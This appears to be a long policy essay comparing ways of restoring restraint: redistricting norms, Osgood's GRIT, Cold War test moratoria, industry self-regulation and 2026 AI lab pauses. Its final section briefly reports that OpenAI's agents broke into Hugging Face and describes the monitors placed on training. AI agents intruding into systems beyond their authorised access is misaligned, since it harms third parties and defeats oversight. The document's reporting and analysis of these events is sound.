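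After 1900, parties redrew congressional districts less often, though no truce or statute stopped them. Engstrom's main explanation is that landslides in the mid-1890s left many state legislatures under one party's control. A party that keeps winning on its own map has little reason to change it, and its opponents lack the power to. Democrats held every seat in Louisiana's legislature from 1900 to 1964, and the state kept the same congressional districts from 1912 to 1966. Nationally, one party replaced the other's map 45 times between 1840 and 1898, but only 16 times between 1900 and 1962.

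Rural legislators had a further reason to leave the maps alone, because new ones would have given more seats to the growing cities. The calm therefore left city voters underrepresented. By 1962 the largest district in a state had, on average, twice as many people as the smallest. In Michigan one district had 802,994 people and another had 177,341. In the South, one-party rule also depended on keeping black citizens from voting.

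The parties also kept what they had gained, because the winners' maps stayed in force after the fighting stopped. Between 1900 and 1962, Democrats could expect almost 60% of a state's seats for half the vote where they had drawn the map, and Republicans could expect about 56% where they had.

The Supreme Court ended this arrangement in 1964 by requiring districts of equal population, which meant that states had to redraw after every census. They could still redraw more often, but mostly did so just once a decade. Engstrom's figures suggest that this norm may have lasted partly because few politicians had much to gain by breaking it, and not through forbearance alone. From 1972 to 2005, a map passed by one party alone was in force only about 10% of the time, so new majorities seldom inherited a rival's gerrymander and seldom had the motive that had driven Ohio.

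### Does hitting back restore restraint?

Tushnet addressed his tit-for-tat advice to a party already in a fight, whoever started it. He worried that opponents might be breaking old norms to establish new ones, and that a party that trusted the old norms to survive would be "playing the patsy". As a proportionate reply, he suggested withholding the unanimous consent that the Senate relies on for routine business.

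Levitsky and Ziblatt warn in *How Democracies Die* (2018) that Democrats who copied Republican tactics would speed up the damage to democratic norms. They point to Venezuela, where opponents of Hugo Chávez tried a coup, a general strike and an election boycott and ended up weaker. But Venezuela is weak evidence about milder retaliation, such as a filibuster, because a coup is far more extreme.

Tushnet's post gives no example of a norm that came back because someone retaliated. In 2025, Senate Democrats did something close to what he suggests by refusing quick votes on nominees, but this only provoked another rule change. Ohio and New Jersey are also discouraging examples, since the parties there retaliated promptly against each other for years and the conflict continued. A defender of tit-for-tat could fairly reply that neither party in Ohio ever offered cooperation for the other to return.

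Missouri in the 1930s is a better case for retaliation. After the state lost seats following the 1930 census, its Republican legislature passed a gerrymander. The Democratic governor vetoed it, which forced a statewide election for all thirteen seats. Democrats won every seat with 62% of the vote, and Republicans gave in, but the map they accepted favoured Democrats. Retaliation ended the dispute on the winner's terms without producing a neutral rule. The threat against an Alito filibuster worked in much the same way.

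Both camps argue from a biased sample. Failed repairs are harder to find than successful ones, which leave an amendment or a commission to study. A failed repair may leave only a forgotten proposal, like Frist's 100 hours of debate. Cases where politicians quietly went back to following a norm are also hard to find, because there is no event to record. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of attempted repairs, successful or not, that could be used to estimate how often retaliation helped.

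The redistricting fight may soon provide another case of repair. After the 2026 elections, National Journal's *A détente in the redistricting wars?* (2026) described Democrats as waiting to decide whether to continue. If a pause follows, Tushnet's side could credit California's reply, but the new maps' disappointing results could explain it just as well. Either party could also resume redrawing. Shortly before the vote, *How the midterms will determine the next phase of the redistricting wars* (Wolf, 2026) counted up to 12 states where Democrats might be able to redraw maps before 2028, and 16 that Republicans controlled and could redraw on their own.

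## How rival states have reversed an escalation

During the Cold War, no higher authority could hold the United States or the Soviet Union to a promise, whereas Congress could write the two-term custom into the Constitution and courts can enforce a redistricting commission's map. The two rivals were therefore in a position closer to that of the AI labs. They still reversed parts of their arms race, sometimes beginning with a unilateral concession.

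### Osgood's GRIT

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for this in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He thought the superpowers were stuck because each answered the other's threats and waited for the other to give way first. One of them could break the deadlock with a series of small concessions that the other had not asked for. He called the method GRIT, for "graduated reciprocation in tension reduction". Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reproduces several of his rules for the side that moves first. The main ones are these:

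- Announce each step before taking it, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. Otherwise the rival may take a cut for a budget saving or a sign of weakness.
- Carry the step out whether or not the rival returns it, and keep the series going for a considerable time, even if trouble breaks out elsewhere.
- Keep the first steps small enough to be safe, and take larger risks only as the rival responds.
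- Invite a return, but let the rival choose its form, since it may have nothing equivalent to give up.
- Make the step checkable, so that the rival can see it happen without having to trust anyone.
- If the rival exploits a concession, take back enough to cancel its gain and no more, then resume the series.

Osgood's 1980 version has ten rules and puts much more emphasis on protecting the side that moves first, according to the arms control researcher Sarah Bidgood.

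GRIT can end a conflict that tit-for-tat would prolong. Two tit-for-tat players who have both just defected will keep defecting, because each copies the other. If player A makes one concession and then goes back to tit-for-tat, B copies the concession in the next round, but in that same round A copies B's last defection, so the two take turns defecting. If A concedes twice in a row, B copies the first concession while A makes the second, and both cooperate from then on. With the earlier payoffs, A gives up 1 point by conceding alone (0 instead of 1) and then gains 2 in every later round (3 instead of 1).

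A cannot know in advance that B will respond. With ten rounds left, two concessions gain A 17 points in total if B plays tit-for-tat and lose 2 if B always defects. They are worth making if A sees more than about a one in ten chance of a response. But if each unreturned concession cost 11 points instead of 1, A would need a chance of about 76%. That is a good reason to start small. (Generous tit-for-tat also lets some defections pass, but at random and without telling the rival.)

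Bidgood cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection that small exchanges do not show that a rival will be trustworthy when the stakes are higher, and that the temptation to cheat grows with the stakes. A rival could reciprocate a series of small concessions in order to exploit a later one.

### GRIT in the laboratory

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested GRIT in a long series of experiments. *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) describes one in which 32 individuals and 32 groups played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against one of four programs, which they presumably took to be another person. The GRIT program stated its general intentions, announced specific moves in advance and retaliated to some extent when players exploited it. Another program made deceptive announcements. A third played tit-for-tat without announcements,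 and the last cooperated half the time.

GRIT drew more cooperation than any of the other three programs, from both groups and individuals. The gap had disappeared by the end of the last ten rounds, when all four programs cooperated every time without announcing it. The comparison with tit-for-tat was also uneven, because only GRIT, of the two, could make announcements. Announcements alone cannot explain GRIT's result, since the deceitful program made them too, but honest ones might also have helped tit-for-tat.

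In *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983) classified 87 people as cooperators or competitors. Each played ten rounds against a program that cooperated half the time, then ten more against GRIT, tit-for-tat or unbroken cooperation. Both types responded cooperatively only to GRIT. Even the cooperators did not respond cooperatively to ten rounds of unexplained cooperation, which supports Osgood's rule about announcing each step.

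A promise also seems to work better without conditions. Players told in a note that the other side would cooperate whatever they did cooperated more than players whose note offered cooperation only in return. Both groups did better than players who got no note. The evidence for measured retaliation is weaker. Adding tit-for-tat to GRIT brought no advantage in a game with 120 players.

These players risked very little, and the experimenters controlled the opponent. A government that makes concessions also has to persuade its generals, allies and voters to accept them.

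### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting nuclear tests on its own. According to the National Security Archive, this put Washington under great political pressure. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of talks in Geneva, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States and Britain stopped testing when the talks opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union had resumed testing that autumn and did not stop until a few days later.

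Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that continued Soviet testing released the United States from its offer to suspend tests. He kept the suspension in place "for the time being", but warned that he would have to reconsider if the Soviet Union did not stop soon. It did stop, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tested no nuclear weapons for almost three years. Under strict tit-for-tat, the United States would have resumed testing at once, which would probably have prevented this pause.

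The moratorium consisted only of separate declarations, which soon began to diverge. In August 1959 Eisenhower extended the American suspension to the end of the year, overruling the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, as Time reported. Days later the Soviet government promised not to test unless "the Western Powers" did, as quoted in The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959). That wording could include France, which had promised nothing and was preparing to test a bomb in the Sahara, so a French test could end the Soviet promise. In December, Eisenhower let the American pledge expire. His *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) said that from January 1960 the United States would be free to resume testing but would announce it first.

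France exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and its fourth in April 1961. The Soviet Union complained but did not resume testing. In July 1960 it threatened to do so if the United States went ahead with underground research explosions, the New Zealand Press Association reported. It made its next threat in May 1961, when, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Talks*, the Soviet delegate in Geneva said that his country would resume testing if France or any other Western power tested again. He accused Britain and the United States of encouraging the French tests and sharing the results, and both countries denied it.

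France held no further test that summer. On 30 August the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming tests anyway, and it exploded a bomb two days later. In a statement quoted by Time, it blamed "the pressure of the policy of leading NATO powers".

American intelligence gave a different explanation in the U.S. State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961). It held that Soviet commanders increasingly needed tests, most urgently to develop missile defences, and that the Berlin confrontation then gave Khrushchev a political reason as well. He probably decided in late July to resume testing, but work on the test sites had already been under way for many months. The department's fuller *Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) adds that Soviet leaders had probably expected the Americans to resume first and take the blame.

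These are an adversary's judgements, but the months of preparation cast doubt on the claim that NATO had forced a sudden change of course. The French tests look more like an excuse than a cause. The moratorium also had a deeper weakness, which was that it stopped explosions but not the work that made each side want them. In his 1959 statement, Eisenhower promised that American weapons research would continue, and the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the question of resuming tests dominated arms control discussions when Kennedy took office in 1961.

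Kennedy's first reply, his *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961), ordered only tests that would produce no fallout and kept his offer to ban all others open until 9 September. Khrushchev turned the offer down, and by the following April the United States had also resumed testing in the atmosphere.

### Kennedy's initiative of June 1963

Within two years, Khrushchev accepted almost the same bargain. On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He was giving up little for the moment, since the United States had not done so since the previous November.

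The Diplomat's *Strategic Reassurance* (2014) describes the first Soviet responses. The government printed the whole speech in newspapers with a combined circulation of 10 million and stopped jamming the Voice of America's recording of it. On 11 June it dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen. The United States in turn stopped opposing full status for Hungary's delegation at the UN. On 15 June Khrushchev announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and by 20 June the two governments had agreed to install a hotline. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

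In *The Kennedy Experiment*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a real-world test of the theory that small gestures can reduce hostility enough for serious bargaining to begin. He thought it had succeeded, perhaps too well. Clinton St. Quarterly quotes him as saying that the Soviets began to offer initiatives of their own, which Washington had to return or damage the new mood. West Germany objected more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching. By autumn the exchange was slowing. GRIT describes how a government can start a series of concessions but offers little guidance to one worried about where the series will end.

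It is doubtful that Kennedy was following Osgood. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions* says that he knew the book, and Bidgood found it listed in Kennedy's papers. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT until much later and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. If Bundy was right, the episode tests whether concessions can lead to more concessions, but not whether a government can carry out GRIT as a policy.

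The de-escalation may also have had causes other than conciliatory gestures. An essay in The New York Review of Books credits the shock of coming close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, along with Khrushchev's desperate need to cut the cost of the arms race. The timing partly supports this, because the Soviets had chosen to negotiate before they heard Kennedy's concession. In the same speech, he announced that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister had already agreed to hold test ban talks in Moscow. But eight months had passed since the crisis without a treaty, and the quick series of exchanges began only after the speech.

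The difficulty of verification explains the treaty's terms better than its timing. Negotiators had argued for years about underground tests, which instruments could not reliably distinguish from earthquakes. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviets resisted inspections partly because spying might reveal how far they had exaggerated their number of deliverable weapons. The Hoover Institution adds that they expected the West to have a technical advantage in underground testing. The treaty avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests and banning only those that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. But Khrushchev had refused that arrangement in September 1961, when it was already possible to detect an atmospheric test.

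The Cuban crisis and Soviet economic troubles are therefore the better explanation for Khrushchev's change of mind, while Kennedy's speech may explain why events moved so fast afterwards. A single case isn't enough to separate their effects. The treaty has outlasted the thaw, though both superpowers kept testing underground for decades. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years, but this time neither superpower used that as a reason to leave.

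### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991

The largest exchange of unnegotiated arms cuts came at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range weapons meant for use on a battlefield or at sea. Mikhail Gorbachev announced Soviet cuts in response eight days later.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
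|---|---|---|
| Nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles | Destroy all | Destroy all, along with nuclear mines |
| Tactical weapons on surface ships and attack submarines | Bring ashore and destroy many of them | Remove and destroy some of them |
| Strategic bombers | Take off alert | Take off alert |
| Other steps | Cancel several missile programmes | Stop nuclear tests for a year |

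Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the Soviet promises for Russia in January 1992.

Each side mostly gave up weapons that it had its own reasons to discard. The nuclear security nonprofit NTI describes an American Joint Staff study that found nuclear artillery expensive, trouble-prone and largely obsolete. The Pentagon's policy staff opposed the cut, but the attempted coup against Gorbachev that August convinced Bush that Soviet instability was a serious threat. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, report that Moscow's reasons were much the same, and that its leaders worried most about losing control of tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Small teams on both sides prepared the decision, and the State Department learned of the American plan only at the last moment.

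A negotiated treaty would probably have come too late, because the Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after Gorbachev's reply. But without a treaty, neither side accepted inspections or had to report how many weapons it had destroyed. The Reagan Vision's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* puts the total at about 17,000 warheads, a figure nobody can audit.

The uncertainty became a problem once relations worsened. In 2018 the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review listed the initiatives among the commitments Russia had violated. By American estimates, Russia had up to 2,000 tactical warheads and the United States a few hundred, but no agreed record could settle what Russia was obliged to do. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) discusses the initiatives under the heading "The Pernicious Effects of Arms Control on Extended Deterrence". Extended deterrence is the American promise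 to defend allies with nuclear weapons. The United States had also kept the ability to reverse some of its own withdrawals. Sokov and Potter note that it stored some warheads for ship-launched cruise missiles until 2010, when it decided to retire them.

It is easier to check that a ship carries no missiles than to check that a warhead in a bunker no longer exists. The labs' pauses in 2026 are similarly hard to check, because outsiders can see whether a lab releases a model but not whether it is training one.

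### Did the superpowers return each other's concessions?

Episodes like those of 1963 and 1991 attract attention because the other side responded. Researchers also have to count unanswered gestures to learn whether rivals usually respond. Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street* examines relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. It uses data sets in which coders scored reported events, such as a threat or a trade deal, for hostility or cooperation.

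The method asks whether one country's past conduct helps to predict another's once the second country's own habits are taken into account. In its simplest form, with U for American and S for Soviet cooperation in month t, the equation is

U(t) = a + b × U(t − 1) + c × S(t − 1) + error.

The coefficient b measures inertia and c measures reciprocity. If c is zero, each government is following its own routine, even if the two seem to take turns. Episodes of constitutional hardball are too scattered for this kind of test.

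Goldstein and Freeman found reciprocity among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Relations improved in recent decades in a "two steps forward, one step back" pattern, according to their book's summary. Their related article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), criticises earlier statistical work for measurement errors and for mostly leaving out China. Omitting a third country can mislead, because two rivals may both be reacting to it.

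The equation also shows why Osgood wanted initiatives to continue. Suppose b is 0.5 and c is 0.2 for both sides (invented values). A single 10-point American gesture raises Soviet cooperation by 2 points the next month, and after five months less than 1 point of the effect remains on either side. If the United States repeats the gesture every month, Soviet cooperation settles about 9.5 points higher.

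However, these predictions don't prove that one government's cooperation caused the other's. A shared scare like the Cuban crisis could make both governments more cooperative, one slightly before the other, and this would look like reciprocity in the equation. It is also hard to judge from a friendliness score whether a state would give up a weapon it really wanted to keep.

### What the successes shared

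Three cases are too few to establish what reversing an escalation requires. The moratorium was also only a partial failure, since it stopped all American, British and Soviet tests for 34 months. Still, the exchanges of 1963 and 1991 had several things in common that the moratorium lacked, at least by 1961:

- Each side gave up something it could do without at the time. During the moratorium, by contrast, military pressure to test grew the longer it lasted.
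- The reply came within days and was public. The declarations of 1959 grew looser with each round, until one side was promising only to give notice.
- Both leaders had strong reasons of their own to want calmer relations, after the Cuban crisis in 1963 and the Moscow coup in 1991. In the summer of 1961, Khrushchev was raising the pressure over Berlin.
- The exchange produced something that was harder to undo than a declaration, such as a ratified treaty or the destruction of weapons. A state that had merely suspended its tests could prepare in secret and resume within days of saying so.

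The list excludes formal verification, because the 1991 initiatives had none, and participation by every rival, because France and China did not join the 1963 treaty.

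## Voluntary restraint among competing companies

Competing companies are a closer parallel to AI labs than political parties or states are, because a company that holds back can lose customers to its rivals, which was not a risk for a superpower that stopped testing bombs. American distillers, chemical makers and nuclear utilities have all restrained themselves voluntarily for decades, with very different results.

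### Liquor on television

American distillers kept their advertisements off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948. They did so under a voluntary ban, not government regulation (Los Angeles Times, 1998). The ban was part of the code of their trade association, now called the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States (DISCUS). It did not bind brewers or winemakers, who advertised heavily on television.

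Seagram, a large distiller, broke the ban in small steps. In March 1996 it ran a commercial for Crown Royal whisky during an equestrian event on cable television, and in June it ran the commercial on an NBC affiliate in Corpus Christi, Texas. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996), Seagram said the ban penalised spirits because beer and wine faced no restrictions. The Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey* reported that the Corpus Christi broadcast drew only about 100 calls, with mixed opinions. By September a Boston-area station was showing Seagram's commercials after 9 p.m.

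Politicians objected more than viewers did. Representative Joseph Kennedy II announced a bill in June 1996 that would have written the distillers' ban into law, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. President Clinton asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, to look into liquor advertising. The FCC's chairman called Seagram's commercials "a troubling new development", but the agency did not regulate advertising itself, as the Los Angeles Times pointed out. Congress never passed Kennedy's bill.

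In November 1996, five months after the Corpus Christi broadcast, DISCUS dropped the ban for everyone instead of punishing Seagram. The Minnesota Daily's student editorial *Liquor industry ends era of responsible ads* (1996) predicted that once one local station accepted a liquor advertisement, its competitors would do the same. By April 1998, Seagram's advertisements had run in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets.

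The other distillers who advertised were matching Seagram rather than retaliating against it. An advertisement for a rival whisky would have been worth running whether or not Seagram saw it, and nobody seems to have wanted to hurt Seagram. In a 1996 interview, NPR reported that other distillers would probably join in if Seagram's campaign succeeded. A distiller seeking revenge would not have waited to see whether the campaign worked. Seagram was itself matching the brewers and winemakers, who had never accepted the ban. An AI lab that keeps a promise some of its competitors never made is in much the same position.

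The national networks' own policies against liquor advertising lasted longer. In December 2001 NBC became the first big network to abandon its policy, though it set conditions such as airing the ads only in the late evening. Members of Congress and the American Medical Association attacked the decision, the other big networks did not follow, and NBC reversed its decision in March 2002. NBC had faced the criticism alone. Seagram had also been criticized, but its trade association soon adopted its position.

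Distillers eventually settled on a looser advertising rule. DISCUS's *Semi-Annual Code Report January 2010 June 2010* (2018) describes a code that has them advertise where at least 70% of the audience is 21 or older. About 70% of Americans were that old, so a programme watched by a cross-section of the country would roughly qualify. A review board hears complaints and urges advertisers to change or withdraw anything that breaks the code. DISCUS's *Semi-Annual Code Report July 2005 December 2005* (2018) claims that members had complied with every decision for decades. This record is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because withdrawing one tasteless commercial costs a distiller far less than staying off television.

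### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole American chemical industry suffered for it. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In industry polls, only people living near a plant distinguished between companies. The industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded at the end of the decade with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

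The programme required over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that using less paper in the office could count as a reduction. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled anyone for falling short.

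King and Lenox asked whether members cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic-release reports that factories must file with the federal government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, judged by the smallest spill that a company had to report by law. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

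Firms that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, which meant estimating the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. Their data are therefore better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report steady progress while improving more slowly than non-members.

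King and Lenox suspect that some firms joined for protection, because membership made a dirty company look like a clean one and reduced the pressure on it to improve. They also raise the more innocent possibility that members reported their emissions more carefully at the start. Those members would have looked dirtier than they were and had fewer easy improvements left.

Later work supports the more pessimistic reading on pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods meant to correct for differences between firms that join and firms that don't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of progress.

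*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same researchers, found the opposite effect on accidents. Membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method gave a reduction only about a fifth as large. Perhaps companies pressed each other harder about explosions, which make the news and embarrass the whole industry, than about routine emissions.

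The association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, explain that the auditors check whether a company has a system for setting and reviewing its goals, but do not hold it to any level of emissions. In the published version of that study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 facilities.

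Certification may also have added little, because by the time audits began, the law required non-members to do most of the same things. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

The American Chemistry Council still credits the programme with good results and reports that its companies have a worker safety rate three times better than the chemical industry as a whole. This raw comparison can't separate the programme's effect from other differences between the firms, such as size.

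### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards alongside stricter government rules. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked around 2010.

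INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. Roughly a third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two writing its report. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. A 5 meant serious operational problems and triggered a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

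Once a year, the president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. Any executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 and did not mention the others.

The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. They insured against damage on their own sites through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which could see the grades and charged well-run plants less. No utility had tried to leave INPO, but one that did would have had to show the insurer an equivalent form of oversight, and would probably have faced talk of losing its coverage.

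The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can order a plant to close. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly. But if INPO learns that a utility has broken a federal rule, it must make sure the NRC is told, according to its chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. INPO can also complain to a member's board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend the member.

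INPO helped force change at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant in Pennsylvania, but this took more than three years and a government order. From December 1984, its inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The company's answers did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and sterner letters. Its concerns led the NRC to order the plant shut. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for reopening, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

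The industry's record did improve. The National Commission reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a fall in the rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of its 1980s level. It is much harder to say how much INPO contributed, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators learned from experience. Every company licensed to run an American nuclear plant has belonged to INPO throughout, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry.

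In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaks had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. GAO (2004), the audit office of Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the wider industry and the NRC itself had not properly reviewed what had happened at other reactors. Passing on such lessons was one of INPO's main jobs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has separately complained that INPO inspects some plants too gently and depends on the industry for its money.

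INPO reports near-record performance at the end of 2024, but also a rise in emergency shutdowns the winter before, and says the industry is struggling to halve its number of serious events from the 2021 level. In March 2026 the NRC, the regulator that backs INPO, approved changes that, with related measures, cut its routine inspection hours by 38%. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) attributes the cut partly to the plants' improved performance. The next few years will test whether INPO's influence depends heavily on the NRC.

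### Why the results differed

| | Liquor advertising ban | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a breach gained | New customers, almost at once | Savings on pollution control, with the good name of membership intact | Some savings, but higher premiums and few customers to win |
| Who could see it | Anyone watching | Mostly the company itself, until researchers analysed federal data | Inspectors, other chief executives and the insurer, but not the public |
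| Did one firm's accident hurt all? | No, though one firm's advertisements could bring new laws for all | Yes, through the industry's reputation | Yes, through reputation and stricter regulation |
| Was a regulator behind the rule? | No | Not behind the code, though laws later required much of the same conduct | Yes, with power to close a plant |

The ban on liquor advertising was by far the easiest of these rules to monitor, yet it collapsed within months of a serious challenge. Nobody was ready to penalise Seagram, so what its rivals mainly learned from its visible breach was that they could advertise too. One bad accident could ruin the chemical companies' shared reputation, but this was not enough to make members cut their emissions faster than outsiders did. Each firm could benefit from a better industry reputation without helping to improve it.

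King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". Researchers later found no detectable effect from certifying management systems under Responsible Care, although its auditors were outsiders. INPO's inspectors come largely from the industry, but they examine how a plant runs, and after a bad grade its owner loses money and may lose its licence to operate. What inspectors measure and what happens after a bad report may matter more than who employs them. Designers of a scheme to place outside evaluators inside AI labs should probably settle those two points first.

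INPO had other advantages that are hard to copy. It had few members, and regulation had long limited competition between utilities, so a careful utility had little reason to fear losing customers to a careless one. There are even fewer frontier labs, but they compete fiercely. With only three cases that differ in so many ways, nobody can tell which of INPO's advantages was essential.

### What antitrust law allows

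The chemical association was lenient with its members partly for legal reasons. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can penalise each other for breaking a joint agreement.

The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal almost automatically, notably those that fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Safety is not a general excuse for restraining competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, and rejected the argument that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings.

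Courts are more tolerant of technical standards if experts set them on their merits, through a process that no competitor can rig. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a maker of steel conduit that had packed a meeting with its own voters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. Competitors can usually share test methods or accident reports without much legal risk, as long as each still sets its own prices and output. It is much riskier for them to agree to delay a product, which looks like a limit on output, or to shun firms that refuse to join. AI labs would have to consider these risks before agreeing to pause together.

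INPO mostly stays on the safe side of this line. Its standards concern how a plant runs, not how much electricity it sells, and its members do not use it to share data on power markets. The NRC, not INPO, has the authority to order a plant to close. Competitors that want a stricter limit than they can safely agree on among themselves may still lobby together for a law that imposes it on all of them, since antitrust law generally allows joint appeals to the government.

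## Attempts by AI labs to restore restraint in 2026

In July 2026, employees of rival AI labs jointly asked the US government to help create a way to slow AI development. Antitrust law generally allows this kind of joint lobbying. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each held back some of their own training, but both kept releasing stronger models.

### A joint request and a lone pause

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, asked the government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down, without asking anyone to do so yet, because labs may soon automate their own research and progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results.

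The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Deseret News (2026) counted 1,376 names in August, at least a quarter of them anonymous. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added he would like the labs to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. Executives gave up little by signing, and the statement contained no promise that a lab could later break.

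After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then resumed the work in stages. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in an unreleased model called Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing development at that level.

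Anthropic took the opposite position a week later. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it published a 186-page report on 14 August and said that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the report's safeguards.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Automated monitors now check such training whenever it involves tools, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the training they monitor. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

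OpenAI was mainly responding to its own test results and its own rule, though the headline about it blinking first suggests a contest with Anthropic. The case is a good example of a safety framework working as written, since a capability threshold led a lab to slow down while its main rival carried on. The example may not last, because OpenAI said at the same time that it was rewriting the framework.

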